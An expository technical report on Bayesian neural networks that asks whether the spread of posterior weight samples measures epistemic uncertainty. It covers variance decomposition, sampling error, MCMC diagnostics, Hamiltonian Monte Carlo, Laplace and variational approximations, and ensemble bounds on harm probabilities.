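# Does the Variance of Posterior Weight Samples Measure a Neural Network's Epistemic Uncertainty?

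## What is a posterior over weights, and what is its spread meant to measure?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, into a prediction, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training searches for a single setting of the weights that fits the training examples well. Many other settings usually fit about as well, and some of them give different predictions on new inputs. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over settings. Researchers draw samples from this distribution, each of which is a complete network, and compare them.

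People often claim that the spread of such samples measures the network's epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of knowledge, and that the spread shrinks with more training data. The claim holds exactly in some simple models. A model with a single weight shows what the claim means and where it is ambiguous.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior, p(w), is the probability distribution that a modeller assigns to the weights w before looking at any data. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the training data D if the weights were w. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after the update on the data:

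p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator does not depend on w and only makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the outcome y for a new input x, one averages over every setting of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Ordinary training often minimises squared error plus "weight decay", a penalty on large weights. MacKay explains in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* that the squared error corresponds to an assumption of Gaussian noise and the penalty to a Gaussian prior, so a minimum of their sum is a peak of the posterior. The Bayesian treatment also includes the width of that peak and any other peaks.

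Now take a network with one weight, which multiplies its input by w. The data follow y = wx + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and the prior on w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Let every one of the n training inputs equal 1, so that each observation is just w plus noise. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

−w²/2 − Σ(yᵢ − w)²/2

The terms that contain w sum to −(1 + n)w²/2 + wΣyᵢ, which is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean Σyᵢ/(1 + n) and variance 1/(1 + n). The posterior variance is 1 with no data, 0.1 after 9 examples and 0.01 after 99. If the nine observations average 2, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.32 and a mean of 1.8, slightly below 2 because the prior is centred on zero.

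The observed values of y move the centre of this posterior but do not affect its width. Because the model treats the noise level as known, the variance is 0.1 whether the nine observations nearly agree or vary widely. The width depends on the amount of data and the model's assumptions, not on how well the model fits.

### Splitting the variance of a prediction

Even someone who knew w exactly could not predict the next y exactly, because of the noise. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or a better model could in principle reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to the distinction.

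*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to the contrast between probability as a stable frequency and probability as a degree of belief, which Ian Hacking discussed in 1975, and follows them through risk modelling into machine learning in the 2010s. It also notes that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Kendall and Gal (2017) give a useful example in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* A network that estimates distance from a single photograph should be very uncertain about a featureless wall, and they class this uncertainty as aleatoric because more photographs of the same kind would not help. A second camera might well help, though, so whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the modeller holds fixed.

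Once the model and its inputs are fixed, a short calculation separates the two. For a given input x, let m(w) be the mean prediction of the network with weights w, and let v(w) be the variance of y around that mean. With w fixed, the mean of y² is v(w) + m(w)². Averaging over the posterior gives E[v(w)] + E[m(w)²]. Subtracting the square of the overall mean, which is E[m(w)]², leaves the law of total variance:

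Var(y) = E[v(w)] + Var[m(w)]

E[v(w)] is the average noise, the aleatoric part. Var[m(w)] is the predictive variance, which measures how much the networks' mean predictions for this input differ from one posterior sample to another. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, treat this variance as the epistemic part. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any distribution over weights, good or bad. Interpreting Var[m(w)] as a measure of ignorance is a further step, and the measure can be no better than the distribution used to compute it.

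In the one-weight model m(w) is wx and v(w) is always 1, so

Var(y) = 1 + x²/(1 + n)

At x = 1, the total falls from 2 at n = 0 to 1.1 at n = 9 and 1.01 at n = 99. It approaches 1 rather than 0 because more data doesn't reduce the noise.

With a real network, one estimates both terms from S samples of the weights. For each sample, Kendall and Gal's networks output a mean and a noise variance for every pixel of an image. The variance of the S means estimates the epistemic term, the average of the S noise variances estimates the aleatoric term, and their sum estimates the total variance.

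### Mutual information, the counterpart for classification

A classifier outputs a probability p for each class, and the usual measure of its uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit when two classes each have probability 1/2. The counterpart of predictive variance is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

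Suppose the posterior consists of two equally probable networks that classify a photograph as cat or dog. One gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both networks instead give "cat" a probability of 0.5, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each network's own entropy is also 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. The averaged prediction alone therefore doesn't show whether the networks' predictions are confident but conflicting, or whether both networks give cat and dog equal probability because the photograph is ambiguous.

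The law of total variance separates the two cases in a similar way. If "cat" is coded as 1 and "dog" as 0, the total variance is 0.25 in both. Where the networks contradict each other, 0.09 of this is noise and 0.16 is disagreement; where they agree, all of it is noise. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) approximates mutual information as a rescaled variance by expanding the entropy to second order around the averaged prediction. For the contradicting pair, this approximation gives 0.46 bits, while the exact value is 0.53.

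*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the weights. Because mutual information is symmetric, it is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights that would come from learning the label, which explains much of its appeal. Houlsby and colleagues used this symmetry in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) to choose which examples to label next. Their method selects the example for which the parameters "disagree about the outcome the most". In the one-weight model at x = 1, both reductions equal ½ log₂(1 + 1/(1 + n)), which gives 0.5, 0.07 and 0.007 bits at the three values of n, falling as the variance falls.

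Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split is useful in practice. They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 20 units, on 750 points from a curve whose noise varied along its length. The estimated mutual information was high where points were scarce, but the total uncertainty was not a good guide to those regions. They then used each measure to choose new training points for 150 rounds. Mutual information led to a better average log-likelihood on test data than total uncertainty did (−1.79 against −1.92). On a problem with two-peaked noise, the results were almost the same (−2.04 against −2.06) because the two measures rose and fell together. These are toy problems, each repeated only five times, but they show that disagreement between samples can indicate where data are scarce when total uncertainty does not.

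### How the idea reached neural networks

The posterior has a formula for one weight but generally not for a network with thousands of weights, and much of the field's history is a search for substitutes. *The Language of Uncertainty*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, finds the earliest recognisable Bayesian neural network in 1989 work by Tishby, Levin and Solla at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In the early 1990s MacKay fitted a Gaussian around a peak of the posterior, took its width from the curvature there, and obtained what he called error bars on both the weights and the network's outputs. Buntine and Weigend, in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*, also estimated the uncertainty of weights and predictions.

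In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead of a Gaussian fit. MCMC methods draw correlated samples from a distribution by a guided random walk. Neal trained a network with 16 hidden units on 200 examples of a simulated robot arm. Averaging the outputs of 250 sampled networks gave a slightly lower test error than any conventionally trained network he tried, and the sampled outputs varied more for inputs outside the region of the training data.

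Sampling of this kind required too much computation for the much larger networks of the 2010s. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed an alternative that needed less computation, based on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. They left dropout on at prediction time, ran the same input through the network many times, and treated each pass as a sample from an approximate posterior. Their formula for the variance of a prediction is the sample variance of the passes plus a constant for the noise, which is the law of total variance again. Another common substitute, the deep ensemble, trains several networks separately from different random starting points and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate.

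### One claim in two versions

Weight variance is how much the weights differ from one posterior sample to another. It is a different quantity from predictive variance, and the literature uses both to measure epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal introduce epistemic uncertainty by putting a prior on the weights and asking "how much these weights vary given some data", but for regression they compute the variance of the outputs. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, observes that the field usually ties epistemic uncertainty to the parameters after training. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) uses the variance of the predictions. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) uses the parameters, but adds that the model's architecture must be correct, a condition that other statements of the claim often omit.

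In the one-weight model, it hardly matters whether we use weight variance or predictive variance. Weight variance is 1/(1 + n) and predictive variance is x²/(1 + n), so they differ only by a factor of x², which does not depend on the data.

| Training examples (n) | Weight variance | Predictive variance at x = 1 | Predictive variance at x = 3 | Total variance at x = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
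| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

Even here, only predictive variance depends on the input. At x = 0 every value of w predicts 0, so predictive variance there is zero even before any data are observed. The two variances can differ far more in networks with many weights. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that the weights can stay uncertain after the data have determined the function.

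### Three meanings of "converge"

People who say that the variance of posterior samples converges may mean any of three things, which are easily confused. *Bayesian Neural Networks*, an online tutorial for beginners, correctly states that a large set of sampled networks comes to match the posterior, and that the distributions narrow when there is plenty of data. But it uses N for both the number of samples and the number of training examples. This report uses S for the first and n for the second.

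Increasing S with the data held fixed makes the estimate of the variance more accurate because it reduces the Monte Carlo error, the error from using a finite number of samples in place of the whole posterior. It does not reduce the variance itself. In the one-weight model with nine examples, the variance of the sampled weights settles at 0.1 as S grows.

Increasing n changes the posterior itself. Going from 9 examples to 99 cuts the variance from 0.1 to 0.01. This narrowing is called contraction, and it is the sense in which the spread is supposed to track ignorance. If the variance stops changing as a researcher draws more weight samples, S is large enough, but this doesn't show whether n is large enough.

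If the model is wrong, a small variance doesn't guarantee that the posterior is concentrating on the true value. MacKay raised this problem early on in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, where he notes that his criteria for choosing informative data all assume a correct hypothesis space, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

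## How many samples does the variance need?

As S grows, the estimated variance approaches the posterior variance at the rate given by ordinary sampling theory. For a bell-shaped posterior, about 200 independent samples typically put the estimate within 10% of the true variance. If a small minority of networks differs sharply from the rest, the same precision can take thousands of samples, and with some priors no number of samples is enough.

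### From samples to a variance

Suppose a researcher draws S settings of the weights independently from the posterior and computes one number g from each, such as a single weight or the network's mean prediction for one photograph. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of g over the posterior. By the law of large numbers, the average of the S values approaches μ as S grows, if μ is finite. The same law justifies the usual way of predicting with a Bayesian network, which is to average the predictions of the sampled networks instead of integrating over all weights. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* calls this method "simple Monte Carlo".

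The law of large numbers also applies to g² if its mean is finite. Since σ² equals the mean of g² minus the square of the mean of g, the sample average of g² minus the square of the sample average of g approaches σ² as the number of samples grows.

For small S this estimate is too low on average, because the sample mean ḡ lies closer to the sampled values than μ does. In symbols,

Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² = Σ(gᵢ − μ)² − S(ḡ − μ)²

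The expected value of the first term on the right is Sσ². The variance of ḡ is σ²/S, so the second term has an expected value of σ², which leaves (S − 1)σ². The unbiased estimator therefore divides by S − 1:

s² = Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)²/(S − 1)

Dividing by S instead gives (S − 1)/S of the true variance on average, which is half of it for two samples, 80% for five and 97% for thirty. Kendall and Gal's formula divides by S, which hardly matters with 50 samples but can distort a comparison between small ensembles. Ten networks will appear to have 12.5% more variance than five only because there are more of them.

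The estimate of mutual information has a similar bias. In the earlier example of two equally probable networks that contradict each other about a cat, two random draws pick the same network half the time, which makes the estimate zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.27 bits, half the true value, as with the variance.

### The standard error

The law of large numbers describes the limit and gives no guidance about five samples or fifty. For that we need the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over repeated draws. If g has a Gaussian distribution over the posterior, (S − 1)s²/σ² follows the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of S − 1 squared standard Gaussian variables. Its variance is 2(S − 1). From this Ahn and Fessler (2003), in *Standard Errors of Mean, Variance, and Standard Deviation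 Estimators*, obtain the standard error of s² as a fraction of σ²:

√(2/(S − 1))

| Samples (S) | Relative standard error | Range of 95% of estimates, if the true variance is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.79 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.30 to 2.11 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.55 to 1.58 |
| 201 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 0.91 to 1.09 |

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of S, so reducing it to 1% takes about 20,000 samples. The formula does not include the number of weights, d, so 201 independent samples estimate the variance of a single weight or prediction as accurately in a network with a billion weights as in a network with one. However, each sample is much harder to obtain in the larger network.

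Small samples also tend to underestimate the variance. MathWorld gives the skewness of the sample variance as √(8/(S − 1)), or 1.4 for five samples, so about 59% of five-sample estimates fall below the true variance, while a few lie far above it.

Many plots show the standard deviation, whose relative error is about half that of the variance. *Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of Gal's thesis, used 1,000 dropout passes to plot a network's uncertainty about atmospheric carbon dioxide, and described 10 as enough for "a reasonable estimation". By the Gaussian formula, the standard deviation from 10 passes has a relative error of about 24%. That seems accurate enough for a shaded band in a figure, but not for a decision that depends on whether the variance exceeds a threshold.

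Posteriors need not be bell-shaped. Rosenthal, in *Mean Squared Error of Variance Estimators*, derives a formula that covers other shapes. With the divisor S − 1, it makes the squared relative error

2/(S − 1) + γ/S

Here γ is the excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and large when much of the variance comes from rare, extreme values. For the two equally probable networks it is −2, so the relative error at S = 5 is 32%, compared with 71% for a Gaussian. The formula requires the fourth moment, the average of (g − μ)⁴, to be finite. If it isn't, the estimate can still converge, but it has no finite standard error.

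The same derivation shows that S − 1 isn't the best divisor for every purpose. With five samples from a Gaussian, dividing by 5 instead of 4 lowers the typical error from 71% to 60%, because the smaller estimates scatter less. But averaging the estimates from many independently sampled ensembles removes the scatter and leaves the bias from dividing by 5.

Other summaries of the posterior can need many more samples. The paper on the R package *bayesics* (2026) describes a regression on 25 simulated observations, in which the error at the lower end of a 95% interval was three to four times the error reported for posterior means. Estimating that endpoint as precisely as the mean would take roughly 9 to 16 times as many samples. Estimating the full shape of a distribution takes even more. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb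 and colleagues, 2026) used 10 million samples to plot the joint density of two weights.

### Correlated samples

All of this assumes independent draws. MCMC samples are correlated, so S of them usually carry less information than S independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give the same precision. For the mean, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, define it as

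S_eff = S/(1 + 2Σρₜ)

where ρₜ is the correlation between values t steps apart and the sum runs over all t from 1 upwards. Suppose ρₜ is 0.99ᵗ, so that neighbouring samples are almost identical. The sum is 99, the denominator is 199, and 10,000 samples are worth about 50.

An effective sample size applies only to the quantity it was computed for. For the variance, it depends on the correlation between squared deviations from the mean, which in a Gaussian chain of this kind is ρₜ². The same 10,000 samples are then equivalent to about 100 independent ones, for a relative error of 14%. The effective sample size can also be smaller for the variance than for the mean. Some samplers produce negatively correlated neighbours, and if ρₜ is (−0.5)ᵗ, 10,000 samples are equivalent to 30,000 independent ones for the mean but only 6,000 for the variance. Vehtari and colleagues warn that a sampler is unlikely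 to beat independent draws for both.

A worse problem arises when a chain never leaves one region of the posterior. Its sample variance settles at the wrong value, and an effective sample size computed from that chain alone can be far too high. Vehtari and colleagues therefore recommend running at least four chains from varied starting points. If the chains get stuck around separate peaks, their version of the effective sample size is close to the number of peaks found, however long the chains run.

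The most common check on such chains is R̂, which compares the spread of the pooled chains with the spread within each one. A value near 1 is supposed to mean that the chains agree. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains of 1,000 draws each and gave one chain a third of the variance of each of the others. Pooling them underestimates the variance by about 17%. Yet the older R̂ stayed well under 1.1, a common threshold for concern, in all 1,000 repetitions, because the chains had the same mean. Their revised R̂ also compares the draws' distances from the median, and it detected the narrow chain. They advise using samples only if R̂ is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is above 400. If the effective sample size for the variance is also 400, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 7%. Neither R̂ nor the effective sample size can detect a region that every chain has missed.

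### When there is no variance to estimate

If the posterior variance is infinite, drawing more samples doesn't help to estimate it. Consider a network that multiplies its input by the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can determine the sum but not the difference. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1, the difference has a finite variance of 2 under both the prior and the posterior, however much data arrive. Its sample variance therefore converges to 2 as more samples are drawn.

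A flat prior gives every value on the real line the same density. If a modeller restricts the difference to an interval of length L, its variance is L²/12, which grows without limit as L does. With no restriction, the posterior over the difference is not a probability distribution. A Markov chain would wander along this direction, and the sample variance of the difference would tend to grow as the chain got longer. The sample variance of the sum would converge as usual, and so would the predictive variance, since predictions depend only on the sum.

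Kobialka and colleagues find a similar dependence on the prior for a linear network with one input, one output and M hidden units. If every weight has a Gaussian prior with variance τ² and the data determine the function, each weight's posterior variance is τ² plus a correction that shrinks as 1/M². The weight variance therefore grows without limit as the prior widens towards a flat one.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a case of this kind in a published method, variational Gaussian dropout. The method gives each weight a "log uniform" prior, with density proportional to 1/|w|. This density has an infinite integral near w = 0, and for standard networks the data generally don't cancel it, so there is no valid posterior. For a classifier with one weight and one training example, they cut the prior off at both ends and then moved the cut-offs outwards.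 Depending on how fast each cut-off moved, the posterior variance went to zero, went to infinity or became undefined.

The method still gives finite variances because it fits a Gaussian to each weight and some of these problems don't affect its objective function. A finite, stable estimate therefore doesn't prove that the posterior has a finite variance. Samples alone may not settle the question either, because, as Vehtari and colleagues note, an infinite variance is typically hard to distinguish from a large finite one.

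### Missing a minority hypothesis

Independent samples from a proper posterior can still give a misleading variance estimate if a small part of the posterior disagrees with the rest. Suppose that networks with 99% of the posterior probability predict 0 for some input, and the remaining 1% predict 1. The predictive variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Ten samples all come from the majority with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the estimated variance is then zero. In most of the other cases, one sample comes from the minority and the estimate is 0.1, about ten times too high. The estimator is unbiased, but no estimate from ten samples can be close to the true variance.

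To include a hypothesis of probability p at least once with 95% probability, S must satisfy

(1 − p)^S ≤ 0.05

which requires S to be at least ln 0.05/ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p. For p = 1% the answer is 299 samples, and for p = 10% it is 29. An ensemble of five misses a 1% hypothesis 95% of the time and a 10% hypothesis 59% of the time.

Including the minority once takes far fewer samples than estimating its effect on the variance accurately. The excess kurtosis in this example is about 95, so by Rosenthal's formula the relative error of the variance is still 57% at S = 299, and reducing it to 10% takes about 9,700 samples. This rarely matters for an average prediction, since leaving out the minority changes the average by only 0.01, but it matters a great deal if the minority predicts a disaster.

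### Can an ensemble bound the Bayesian answer?

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio proposed an AI that would weigh many hypotheses about whether an action causes harm. In an online discussion of the proposal, a critic replied that an ordinary ensemble would do about as well. The critic argued that if training a network amounts to drawing a sample from the posterior, then Hoeffding's inequality gives relatively tight bounds on the probability that full Bayesian inference would produce. When all N members of the ensemble assign a tiny probability to harm, the bound is about 1/N by the critic's estimate.

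Hoeffding's inequality concerns independent values that lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do. The chance that the average of S such values misses the true mean by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2Sε²)

Setting this to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40/(2S)), or about 1.36/√S. The bound holds for any shape of posterior and any number of weights, but it is loose for ensembles of the size that people usually train. It is ±0.14 for 100 networks, ±0.43 for ten and ±0.61 for five.

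This inequality also does not give the 1/S bound for a unanimous ensemble. If 100 networks all output zero, its one-sided version gives an upper bound of 0.12 on the Bayesian probability of harm with 95% confidence, far above 1/S = 0.01. A counting argument gives a tighter bound. Let q be the share of the posterior held by hypotheses that put the probability of harm above some small level δ. The chance that S independent samples include none of these hypotheses is (1 − q)^S, which is at most e^(−qS). If q were 3/S or more, this chance would be below 5%. So if none of the samples puts the probability of harm above δ, q is below 3/S with 95% confidence. The hypotheses above δ contribute at most q to the Bayesian average and the others at most δ, so the average is below 3/S + δ.

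The critic was therefore right that the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/S, but 95% confidence requires 3/S. If q is exactly 1/S, a unanimous ensemble still occurs about a third of the time. (Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a sharper inequality, which reduces to this counting argument when every member reports zero.)

The table shows what we can conclude with 95% confidence when all S members output exactly zero. The last column gives the largest predictive variance, q(1 − q), still possible when the observed variance is zero.

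| Networks (S) | Limit from the one-sided Hoeffding bound | Limit from counting | Largest variance still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 299 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |

The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, and perfect agreement among five networks rules out almost none of that range. Showing that the probability of harm is at most one in a million would take about three million networks.

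The critic accepted that an ensemble cannot bound probabilities far below 1/S, but expected other obstacles to matter first. For example, some hypotheses might predict harm whenever humans would find a situation confusing, which would keep even the exact Bayesian probability of harm from getting very low. This is plausible, but it is a guess about which hypotheses the posterior contains, and the inequality is irrelevant to that guess.

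Both bounds also assume that the action was chosen before anyone looked at the ensemble's outputs. A system that searches many actions for one that every network approves is more likely to find one approved by luck. The simplest correction that covers 1,000 candidate actions at once, with the same confidence, replaces 3/S with 9.9/S.

The larger assumption is that training draws from the posterior. If it draws from some other distribution, the inequalities still hold, but they bound that distribution's average rather than the posterior's. A hypothesis that training never finds will be missing whether we train five networks or a million.

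Even with perfect samples, the argument proves only that the estimate approaches the posterior's variance, whatever that variance means.

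## Do the methods in use sample the true posterior?

For a network with millions of weights, nobody can prove that a set of samples comes from the true posterior. In the most thorough attempt, in 2021, the samples' predictions mostly passed the standard check, but some of the weights failed it badly. Methods that need less computation sample from something other than the posterior, and the spread of their samples can depend on a dropout rate, a step size or a random seed as much as on the data.

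### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the form of MCMC that researchers usually treat as the reference for neural networks. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, so probable settings lie in valleys. Each new sample takes three steps:

1. Push the particle in a random direction by drawing a momentum for each weight from a standard Gaussian.
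2. Let it slide for a fixed time. A computer approximates the motion with many small "leapfrog" steps, each of which needs the gradient of the log posterior over the whole training set.
3. Compare the total energy, which is the height plus half the squared momentum, before and after. Exact motion would conserve it. If the approximation has raised the energy by ΔH, accept the new position with probability e^(−ΔH), and otherwise stay at the old one.

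Because of the last step, a chain that can reach every region will, in the long run, spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

In the one-weight model with nine examples, the posterior is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.32, and the particle swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. After a quarter of a full swing, its distance from the posterior mean is 0.32 times its starting momentum, whatever its starting position. Because that momentum was freshly drawn from a Gaussian, the new position is an independent sample from the exact posterior. A random walk would need many small moves before its position stopped depending on where it started.

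The posterior of a real network has no single period, so researchers have to choose the sliding time. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) chose a quarter-swing for the prior, reasoning that the prior tends to set the scale of the posterior in large networks. Their main test used a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard data set with ten classes. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, and every step used all the photographs. Larger steps would have reduced the computation, but a step 50 times as large cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%.

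They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, or 720 in total. This took more than 60 million passes through the training data, on 512 of Google's TPU chips. If the samples were independent, 720 of them would estimate the variance of a bell-shaped posterior to within about 5%. It is harder to tell whether the samples represent the posterior.

### What the chains agreed on

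Izmailov and colleagues checked their chains with R̂, which they describe as the ratio of the pooled variance to the average variance within a chain. If two chains have means of 0 and 2 and each has a variance of 1, the ratio is 2.

R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and about 98% on a set of film reviews. It was also low for most of the individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space.

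This is better evidence about the mean of the predictions than about their variance. Izmailov and colleagues used the classic R̂, which can miss a chain with the wrong variance. Their threshold of 1.1 is also much looser than the one Vehtari and colleagues recommend.

Compared directly, the chains' predictions differed somewhat. One chain's averaged prediction had the same top class as the average of the other two on 94.0% of test images, and the total variation distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities) averaged 0.074. Some of this gap would remain even with perfect sampling, because each chain has only 240 samples. On some images, the probability a chain gave the correct class swung between near 1 and near 0. If the chain spent equal time at both, the predictive variance would be close to its maximum of 0.25.

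### Did the chains cover the posterior?

In a later online discussion, a critic argued that the HMC chains had not sampled the true posterior. Good mixing in the predictions was not enough, the critic said, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. Simple functions correspond to far more weight settings than complex ones, and chains that jumped rapidly between regions might spend too much time in small regions and too little in large ones. The critic cited the poor R̂ values for some weights and a finding that the HMC networks generalised worse than networks trained in the usual way, which should not happen with exact Bayesian averaging.

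That last piece of evidence rests on a misreading of the results. On ordinary test images, HMC was right 89.6% of the time and a conventionally trained network 83.4%. HMC did badly only on artificially corrupted images, where its average accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 71.0% for the single network and 77.0% for a deep ensemble of 50. Bayesian averaging isn't guaranteed to do best on corrupted images after training on clean ones, so we can't infer much about the sampler from this result.

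Agreement between chains can't show that each function has the right probability. Suppose the posterior contains only two functions, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and that on some input, A predicts 1 and B predicts 0. The true predictive variance is 0.09. A sampler that spends half its time on each function gives a variance of 0.25. If every chain does this, the chains agree and R̂ for the prediction is still 1.

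However, poor mixing in the weights doesn't show that a sampler gives functions the wrong probabilities. A network's hidden units can trade places, along with their connections, without changing its function, so every function has many equivalent copies in weight space. If two chains stay around different copies, R̂ for the weights can be enormous while both chains give the correct predictive variance. A layer of 16 hidden units has about 21 trillion orderings, and no chain will visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Estimating predictive variance doesn't require visiting them all, because each symmetric copy of the posterior contains all the functions in the right proportions. But a sampler that misses the other copies will usually get the weight variance wrong.

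The critic's proposed mechanism also seems unlikely. If a chain moves freely between a large region and a small one, HMC's acceptance rule makes the time it spends in each proportional to that region's posterior probability, which already takes volume into account. Chains that rarely move between regions are a more serious problem. The number of chains in each region then depends on where they started, and the samples will miss any large region that no starting point leads to. Izmailov and colleagues concede that undiscovered regions could in theory contain most of the posterior. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) calls their experiment the largest use of HMC on a Bayesian neural network, and notes that Sharma and colleagues questioned in 2023 whether its chains fully explored the posterior.

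So the predictive variance from these chains is probably the best estimate anyone has for a network of that kind. The weight diagnostics are poor and the prediction diagnostics are good, but neither settles whether the estimate is correct.

### The Laplace approximation

The Gaussian that MacKay fitted around a peak of the posterior is now called the Laplace approximation. Its covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at the peak, so its spread depends only on the curvature at that point. In the one-weight model the second derivative is 1 + n, so the Laplace variance is 1/(1 + n), which is exact because that posterior is Gaussian.

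A Laplace approximation fails when the posterior has several peaks with different predictions. Suppose two equally probable peaks give predictions centred on 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true predictive variance is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, but a Laplace approximation around either peak gives 0.01.

The size of H also limits what can be computed, because H has d² entries, which is over 100 trillion for a network with 11 million weights. A common shortcut, which Jordahn and colleagues use, is to apply the approximation only to the last layer. The earlier weights stay fixed and contribute nothing to the variance. Jordahn and colleagues also tuned the variance of the prior to get good predictions on held-out data. That is sensible if the aim is prediction, but it makes the resulting spread depend partly on the tuning.

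### Variational inference

Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over the approximating distribution q. The usual "mean-field" family gives each weight its own Gaussian, independent of the others.

Consider a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights have Gaussian priors with variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1. In all n training examples x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the data give information only about the sum of the weights. As n grows, the exact posterior variance of each weight, (1 + n)/(1 + 2n), approaches ½, while the mean-field variance, 1/(1 + n), approaches zero.

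| | Exact, n = 9 | Mean-field, n = 9 | Exact, n = 99 | Mean-field, n = 99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of each weight | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Predictive variance at (1, 1) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Predictive variance at (1, −1) | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.020 |

In the exact posterior, if one weight is high, the other must be low. Independent Gaussians can't represent this relationship, and the closest fit avoids improbable combinations by making both weights' distributions too narrow. The predictive variance is then nearly twice the true value for inputs like those in training. For the input (1, −1), about which the data provide no information, it is 10 or 100 times too small, and more data make this error worse.

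A related limitation applies to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. On some simple data sets, no mean-field Gaussian over the weights can fit two separate clusters confidently and also be more uncertain in the gap between them.

### A weight spread that grew with the data

Variational inference can also make the fitted weight spread increase with more data. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. Each network turned a molecule into 64 numbers, called features, and predicted a chemical property from a weighted sum of them. The output layer's weights had a mean-field Gaussian distribution, fitted with a standard Gaussian prior, and each earlier weight had a single value.

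One of the properties was how a compound divides between octanol and water. When the share of the data used for training rose from 1% to 20%, the average standard deviation of the output weights increased from 0.05 to 0.11, while the uncertainty of the predictions fell. Choi and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times and found the same pattern on five other molecular data sets.

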